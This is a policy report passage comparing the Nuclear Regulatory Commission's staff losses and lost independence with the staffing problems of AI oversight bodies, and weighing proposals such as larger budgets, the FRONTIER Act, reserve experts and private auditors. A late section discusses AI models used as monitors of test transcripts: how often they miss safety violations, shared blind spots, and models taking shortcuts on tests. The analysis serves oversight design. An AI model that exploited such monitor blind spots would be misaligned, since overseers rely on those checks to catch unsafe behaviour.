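The agency still found it hard to recruit. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 let it hire some people directly, pay more flexibly and award larger bonuses. By July 2026 it had used only the bonus power, giving 18 employees a total of $335,000, an average of about $18,600, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. NRC officials said they first needed to finish a reorganisation and a new workforce planning tool, which they had already delayed several times. The NRC was therefore partly responsible for the failure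 to use its new powers.

### The 2025 order and the removal of a commissioner

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order accusing the NRC of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the cost of having too little nuclear power. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), required the agency to:

- reorganise with advice from the administration's cost-cutting team, known as DOGE, and reduce its staff, though the units that license new reactors could grow;
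- decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of existing ones within a year;
- shrink its expert advisory committee on reactor safety to the minimum the law allows;
- propose a complete revision of its rules within nine months and finish it within 18.

The order also caps the hourly fees the NRC can charge for each review. Once the fees reach the cap, the agency can't bill the company for any more work, so the NRC itself would have to pay for an extra check on a difficult design.

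In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In July a second commissioner, Annie Caputo, announced that she would resign to spend more time with her family. Axios (2025) reported that a DOGE employee had joined the agency by then, and quoted a former chairman, Stephen Burns, who worried about morale.

The White House now reviews all the NRC's draft rules before publication, and the Energy Department has taken over some of the NRC's authority. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, concluded that the NRC could no longer set safety standards without White House interference. Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, told senators that the NRC still made its safety decisions independently of the Energy Department, and that the White House review had left most of the commission's technical work intact.

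### Who left

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Staff at the start of 2025, in full-time equivalents | About 2,800 |
| Permanent employees who left, January 2025 to 19 April 2026 | 510 |
| Share of leavers who retired | 67% |
| Leavers who took a government offer of deferred resignation | 112 |
| Permanent employees hired in the same period | 59 |

The first figure comes from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports nuclear power, and the others come from the NRC. By these figures, about 18% of the staff left in under 16 months, or 14% a year. At the usual rate of 7% a year, about 255 people would have left, so departures were roughly double the normal number. The agency hired one person for every nine who left.

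The NRC did this without compulsory layoffs. In a 2025 document on its reorganisation, it planned to rely on "natural attrition" and on moving people between jobs. This is kinder to employees, but it means that who leaves depends on who is eligible to retire, and those closest to retirement usually know the most. The Securities and Exchange Commission had the same problem when its longest-serving staff accepted offers to leave.

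The NRC's head of personnel, Jennifer Golder, told the commissioners that many of the employees who left had long service and deep knowledge. Senior leaders had also retired or left for industry, creating what she called a "knowledge vacuum". The agency's top career official, Mirela Gavrilas, left in June 2025. In January 2026, ten posts at office director level still had no permanent holder, including the head of the office that regulates reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026).

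Staff leaving the NRC most often mentioned limits on working from home, as well as stress and pay. The agency has increased its retention payments, but some senior employees have reached the legal limit on their total earnings. Pay and competition from industry therefore contributed to the losses, but the hiring freeze, which lasted until January 2026, stopped the agency from replacing most of the people who left. Its hiring procedures weren't the main obstacle, since it now takes an average of 53 days to hire externally.

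The NRC has its own training scheme, which begins with three months of classes followed by three five-month placements. It took 30 apprentices in 2026, its largest group yet, and will now recruit every year. About 340 of the people who left had retired. Replacing them at 30 apprentices a year would take more than 11 years, even if every apprentice stayed, and the apprentices would still have far less experience than the retirees.

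### The case for a smaller, faster commission

According to the order, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have begun commercial operation. These figures don't show whether the decline came from slow regulation, high construction costs or a lack of applications.

Better evidence comes from the NRC's recent work, which senators discussed in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The agency renewed one plant's licence in under 12 months, nearly halving the normal time and cost of two years earlier. It also approved construction of an advanced reactor for the company TerraPower in less than 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule.

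Nieh said reviews had taken too long because staff studied matters with little effect on safety. He recalled reviewers spending time on a ventilation system that was near a reactor but had no safety function. If much of the old work was like that, the agency could lose some staff without making reactors more dangerous. Artificial intelligence may save more time. An NRC official said it was already shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

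Critics accept that reviews have become faster but dispute the reason given. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, quoted TerraPower's chief executive as saying that the NRC had begun to improve at least four or five years earlier, well before the order. Whitehouse credited Congress's reforms, well-prepared applicants and the agency's experienced staff. Some of the people who made the faster reviews possible may since have left.

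Commissioner Bradley Crowell said the agency was meeting its deadlines while handling applications more or less one at a time. It expects several at once, for different technologies, and he doubted it would have the right skills for all of them. Commissioner Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, worried that pressure to meet deadlines would cause mistakes.

Senator Edward Markey objected that the NRC had cut reactor inspection hours by nearly half. Nieh defended the changes as a response to the industry's good safety record. That may be reasonable, but fewer inspections also give new staff fewer chances to learn, and a missed problem may take years to appear. Licensing speed is weak evidence of whether the NRC would catch such a problem.

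Administration officials have said that the NRC will need to grow to license more reactors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says*. But the White House's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut the agency's funding by 8.1% and its workforce by 196 posts, or 7%, FedScoop reported. The NRC had already had a net loss of more than twice that many people. Even the reduced budget would leave it with roughly 250 more posts than staff, so money isn't the main limit on rebuilding.

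### Protection from the market and from politics

Before 2025 the NRC retained staff fairly well despite competition from industry. Its usual attrition rate was half that of the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000. Demand for nuclear engineers has since risen, so the NRC may need its unused pay powers more than before. But those powers could not have let it hire during a hiring freeze, or persuaded many people to stay when the government was offering them paid leave if they agreed to quit.

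The NRC's legal independence did not prevent any of this. Congress had given commissioners fixed terms, but the president removed one anyway. The agency received money from fees but could not decide how many people to employ. Unlike Naval Reactors, it also had no rule requiring its head to know the technology.

Naval Reactors' formal protection isn't much stronger than the NRC's. The secretaries of energy and the Navy can dismiss its director if they agree, and Congress could cut its budget. Its greatest political advantage is that the people with power over it want what it produces. A president who weakened it would risk losing submarines and aircraft carriers. The NRC's most important work is preventing accidents, and success at that is hard to notice, while companies and politicians quickly notice a delayed licence.

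AI oversight bodies are in much the same position as the NRC. When a test delays a popular model, the drawbacks are obvious, but few people will ever know if the test prevented harm. These bodies may win more political support if their tests also help governments decide which models to buy or how to defend their networks. The government would then be a customer, as the Navy is for Naval Reactors, but this work could also take specialists away from judging whether models are safe for everyone else.

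## Proposals for keeping technical capacity in AI oversight

Most of the current proposals concern the US centre, the smallest of the three AI oversight bodies. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills on AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of those that would reshape the centre appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any still pending will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

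### More money for the US centre

IFP has costed two versions of a larger centre. Its cost model assumes a salary of $195,200 per employee. Applying the model to each version's total gives the staff, contract and computing figures below.

| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $26 million | $84 million |
| Staff | About 57 | About 185 |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
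| Computing | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Work it could do | Basic tests, baseline standards, some research on foreign AI | Everything the AI Action Plan expects of the centre |

Building tests and standards is the most expensive task, at $24.6 million of the larger budget. IFP expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, so engineers could move to other work once the first set was ready. The UK institute's experience suggests that tests will need updating sooner, because even a demanding set of cyber tests can now become too easy for models within a year. If so, the centre would need its test builders permanently.

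The pay assumption also looks low. IFP itself says senior researchers would have to earn more than $195,200, which NIST's special pay authorities allow. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer. Paying 50 engineers that much would add about $40 million a year to the larger budget, before overheads.

Politicians in both parties support a bigger budget for the centre. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the centre needs close to $100 million a year, but Congress has given it $10 million in each of the last three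 fiscal years.

The best argument for more funding is the FDA, whose drug reviews became faster after it hired many more reviewers. However, in 2025 the FDA left most of its new reviewer posts empty even though it had fees to spend, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now has funding for more people than it employs. More money would help the US centre only if the administration also let it hire.

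The Commerce Department could act without Congress. IFP suggests that the department use its Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off investments. That money would suit computers better than long-term staff. Other agencies could also buy tests from the centre. IFP regards this as a stopgap, but it would give the centre paying customers inside government. Having such customers is a large part of what protects Naval Reactors.

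### Writing the centre into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which Obernolte sponsors, would give the centre a legal basis. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The text published by the committee (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish the centre inside NIST under its fourth name since 2023, the "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

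The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice the current appropriation. Obernolte proposed an amendment raising this to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer's sources blamed the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, while FedScoop reported that Obernolte said nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported the increase. Her party will control the House from January, so a new version of the bill could start from a higher figure.

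The $100 million first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have let the centre charge fees and pay technical experts above the civil service scale, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office. The Cato Institute noted that the provision establishing the centre had a sunset clause, so it would have expired unless Congress renewed it. Most Democrats thought the draft overrode too many state laws, which left it almost no chance of passing.

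Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models but doesn't mention the centre. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to two committees that day.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | A centre inside NIST | A centre in the Commerce Department, outside NIST | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
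| Money authorised | $20 million a year | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | None |
| Latest known status | Approved by one House committee | Discussion draft | Introduced and referred to committees |

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the under secretary's post. The new office would have no special hiring powers, very limited fees, and 180 days to write rules on companies' safety frameworks and on licensing auditors. Expedited federal hiring takes three to six months, so some of the experts who should write the rules might arrive after the deadline. The critique also reports that Paul Christiano, the US centre's head of AI safety, had left.

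The FRONTIER Act includes a formal procedure for restricting a dangerous model, which the other two apparently lack. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The company could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

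In June, people with access to the president decided what happened to Mythos and Fable, and the centre's tests seem to have mattered little. A secretary who had to defend a written finding before a judge would need good technical evidence and the people who produce it. In Gailmard and Patty's model, this kind of influence over decisions gives officials a reason to become experts and stay.

Some members of Congress want to move the centre as well. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, and Transformer reports informal talk of moving it to the Energy, State or War departments. The argument for moving it is that the Commerce Department, which houses NIST, exists to promote economic growth, and this could conflict with judging whether products are safe. Japan's old nuclear safety agency, which sat inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power, shows that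 such a conflict is a real danger. The Energy Department also has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. However, reorganising takes up staff time, as France's merger did, and a team of 20 to 35 can't spare much.

A founding law would stop a hostile administration from abolishing the centre without the legislature's approval, and the stability might help with recruitment. But it would not guarantee funding. The Office of Technology Assessment's founding law is still in force, 31 years after Congress stopped funding the office.

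### Reserve experts and private donations

The government could keep a reserve of outside experts so that it would not have to employ every specialist it might need. It would choose and vet them in advance, train them for a few days a year and call them in during a crisis. The Institute for Law & AI studied this approach in *Building AI Surge Capacity*.

A reserve would cost little. For example, if 60 reservists each trained for ten days a year, their training would take 600 working days, less than three full-time employees work in a year. If the government called them all in for four weeks, they would provide more than five person-years of work.

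Preparing reservists in advance matters most. In June the centre's staff tested a model only days before the government forced it offline. A top-level security clearance can take over a year, so an expert whom the government first contacted during the crisis would arrive long after it ended. Reservists would also need permanent staff who knew the current tests and could direct them. When the Office of Technology Assessment briefed Congress within days of the Oklahoma City bombing, it relied on people who had already studied terrorism.

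Many of the best candidates work for AI companies. An engineer from the company under investigation could not take part, and one from a competitor would also have an interest in the result. The EU's scientific panel avoids these conflicts of interest by excluding anyone who works for an AI provider, but this also rules out many people with current knowledge.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains no such reserve. It provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, but only to advise on auditors' licences. IFP says existing ways to borrow staff from other agencies and outside organisations would not be enough even for its limited centre.

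IFP also supports the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to accept money from companies and philanthropists on behalf of NIST. The foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships that are hard to fund with appropriations. Members introduced the bill in the previous Congress and again in this one, but IFP considered its passage uncertain.

The FDA's fees show that industry money can support public experts. Drug companies must pay these fees, which the law sets in advance, even if they dislike a decision, whereas a donor could stop giving. The foundation could reduce this risk by refusing money from any company whose models the centre tests, though that would exclude some of the richest potential donors. IFP intends the foundation to supplement appropriations for core work, not replace them, but Congress might treat donations as a reason to spend less. The FDA's floor on public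 funding exists to prevent Congress from doing this with fees.

### The case for private governance

Even with a bigger budget or a founding law, the US centre would rely mainly on government employees for its technical work. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a private body instead, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation funded by the industry and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and its rules bind every member.

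Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog, with which companies would at first voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He wanted it to start work before the end of the year. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also supported independent testing by a body that could limit access to the most dangerous models (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Within a week, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) described the idea as gaining momentum.

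Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". There was no public sign of the new body by early December.

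The case for a private oversight body is strong. If a specialist waits six months for a government job, the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete will more than double before she starts. A private body could hire her in weeks and pay her $1 million. It would not need an annual appropriation, and it would be exempt from the federal hiring freezes and early retirement schemes through which the SEC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost so many experienced people in 2025.

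Thomas also argues that a private organisation would be more independent, because the president can't dismiss its board. In June 2026 the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* let the president dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, names the Federal Reserve as the only exception (Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). Thomas wants most of the private board's members to be independent, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. He also wants members to serve staggered terms of more than four years.

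Private testing already works on a small scale. The evaluator METR is about as small as the US centre, and in spring 2026 it spent a month examining unreleased models at four companies at once, according to Gadinis.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same advantages, but argues that it never does. This is slightly overstated, since Congress has let the FDA collect industry fees and pay some scientists up to $400,000, and has let the SEC set its own pay scale. But Congress has never allowed pay close to $1 million, and neither agency could stop the government from encouraging or forcing its staff to leave.

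### Who would check the auditors

A private body would need a public supervisor staffed by experts. Thomas wants to build this supervisor around the US centre's testing team. The supervisor would approve the private body's rules and budget, hear appeals, and write its own rules if the private body failed to act. His plan therefore depends on solving the staffing problem that makes private governance attractive, although the supervisor could be smaller than a full regulator.

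The supervisor would also answer to the president. An administration that wanted lenient testing could refuse to approve the budget or veto candidates for the board. Thomas proposes judicial review and limits on the supervisor's power to edit rules, which would make interference slower and more visible.

Industry could exert pressure through the same board. In Thomas's design, an independent candidate needs majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. If industry had ten seats, five governors could block anyone they considered too strict. Thomas expects companies to want their rivals examined closely. They would on some rules, but they also share interests, such as avoiding expensive tests that apply to all of them. Japan's power companies shared that interest when they helped justify a weak rule on power cuts.

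The FRONTIER Act would use competing auditors instead of a single private body. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation". Rep. Trahan's office says the auditor could see unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

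The bill has several safeguards against weak auditing:

- Applicants for a licence must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding.
- The under secretary must revoke a licence if new technology makes the auditor's methods obsolete.
- An auditor also loses its licence if a model it verified proves inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the company failed to fix it.
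- GAO must report every year on whether auditors remain independent.

The rule on failed models gives auditors a good reason to search thoroughly, but it could also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness so they can later prove they gave a warning. A long list of minor faults can hide an important one, and FAA inspections of aircraft makers often found paperwork errors instead of serious risks.

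A bigger problem is that auditors would depend on the companies they audit for income. Each company would choose its own auditor, and only a few companies are large enough to need one. An auditor with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left. The under secretary could reduce the pressure to please clients by assigning auditors to companies.

Someone in government would still have to decide whether an auditor's methods were obsolete, which is about as difficult as running the tests. The FAA's Boeing office had one engineer for about 63 of the company's designees. At that ratio, two or three government engineers would oversee 150 AI auditors. The FAA could at least refuse to certify an aircraft, but the under secretary's office would begin with no authorised budget.

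Gadinis proposes an approach borrowed from accounting, in which a private board would write a standard and independent auditors would check each company against it. The international accounting board began in 1973 as what he calls a club. In 2001 it separated from the industry that paid for it, and its members left their firms and took salaries from a foundation. Since 2009 securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board but not its other decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

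This is a good precedent for writing standards, but accounting rules change slowly and most companies' accounts have much in common. The board also took 28 years to become independent. Auditors need their own overseer too, which in the United States is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created by Congress in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act Section by Section*, from Rep. Wagner's office, describes a current bill that would move the oversight board's work into the SEC and end its control over its own budget. A private or semi-private overseer can therefore lose its independence too, although it takes an act of Congress.

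### AI tools as a substitute for staff

A small public team might be enough if AI can do much of a regulator's technical work. This is plausible because much of the work of testing is reading. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, found a shortcut, or failed because the question was flawed. Evaluators also try many software set-ups to find the one that brings out a model's full ability. AI agents can do both jobs around the clock.

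The evidence from oversight bodies is limited and mixed. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said AI was cutting months off licensing reviews, which shows that the tools save time but not that they catch mistakes. The UK institute measured accuracy and found that its AI reviewer missed 19% of known safety violations, or 51% when it could also read the other model's reasoning.

An AI reviewer that misses 19% of violations could still be very useful. Suppose a test produces 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain violations, and a person needs half an hour to read each one. Reading them all would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years. If staff had time to read only 500, chosen at random, they would find about five violations, whereas the AI reviewer would find 81. If it also raised false alarms on 2% of the harmless transcripts, staff would have 279 transcripts to check,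 which would take about 140 hours.

| Method | Violations found, out of 100 | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read everything | Up to 100 | 5,000 hours |
| Staff read a random 5% | About 5 | 250 hours |
| AI reads everything, staff check what it flags (19% missed) | 81 | 140 hours |
| AI reads everything, staff check what it flags (51% missed) | 49 | 124 hours |

The comparison favours AI, but it treats missed violations as random. An AI reviewer from the same company as the tested model may have the same blind spots and could miss the most sophisticated violations. The only way to find out is to plant known violations and see which ones the reviewer catches, as the UK institute did. That takes specialists who can invent realistic violations. If staff stop reading transcripts themselves, they will gradually lose this skill, as FAA engineers lost practice when they delegated checks to Boeing.

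Oversight bodies that use AI tools also depend on the companies that make them. A developer could change its model without notice, raise the price or withdraw access, and the September dispute over the UK institute's access shows how quickly political disputes can affect access. Using one company's model to examine another's confidential records would cause further problems.

An oversight body could avoid some of this by running open-weight models on its own computers. These models were some months behind the best closed ones in the UK institute's cyber tests, so they would probably be weaker reviewers, but no one else could switch them off. A sensible arrangement would be to use several companies' models for most of the reading and an open-weight model as a check and a backup.

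AI would then reduce the need for staff, but only to a limited extent. It could let 30 specialists read as much as several hundred could without it, which would help the US centre more than the better-staffed UK institute. People would still have to persuade companies to grant access, get findings in front of ministers, and answer for the results.

### Where AI differs from the older cases

The pay gap is much harder to close than it was at the SEC. Private employers paid SEC staff about twice their government salary, while Thomas's $1 million benchmark is about five times IFP's $195,200. Much of an AI company's offer may also consist of shares, which a public body can't match. It also couldn't let an evaluator own shares in a company she tests, because she would profit from a favourable report. A private auditing firm could offer shares in itself, but their value would depend on the firm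 keeping a few AI companies as clients.

Short government careers are less wasteful in AI oversight than they were in nuclear safety, because AI changes quickly and a specialist who arrives from a company already knows the latest methods. This supports Kratsios's tours of duty. But the SEC's recruits took about two years to become fully useful, partly because they had to learn how their agency worked. Tours of three or four years, alongside a smaller permanent staff who remember each company's record, would probably suit AI oversight better than one-year placements.

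Auditors' independence is harder to secure because so few companies develop frontier models. The FRONTIER Act requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry, but most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for one of these companies or may want to. A strict reading of the requirement would leave too few qualified auditors, while a loose one would allow licenses for people who expected to return to work for the companies they audited.

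The most important difference between the FDA and the US centre is that AI developers give the centre access voluntarily. Drug companies pay the FDA's fees because they can't sell a medicine without its approval. AI developers can release a model without the centre's approval, so they don't have the same reason to pay a fee, and they can stop sharing models with it whenever they like. More funding, higher pay and better tools would make the centre's staff more capable, but access would still be voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would give private auditors a right of access to the largest companies, but the centre would not get that right.
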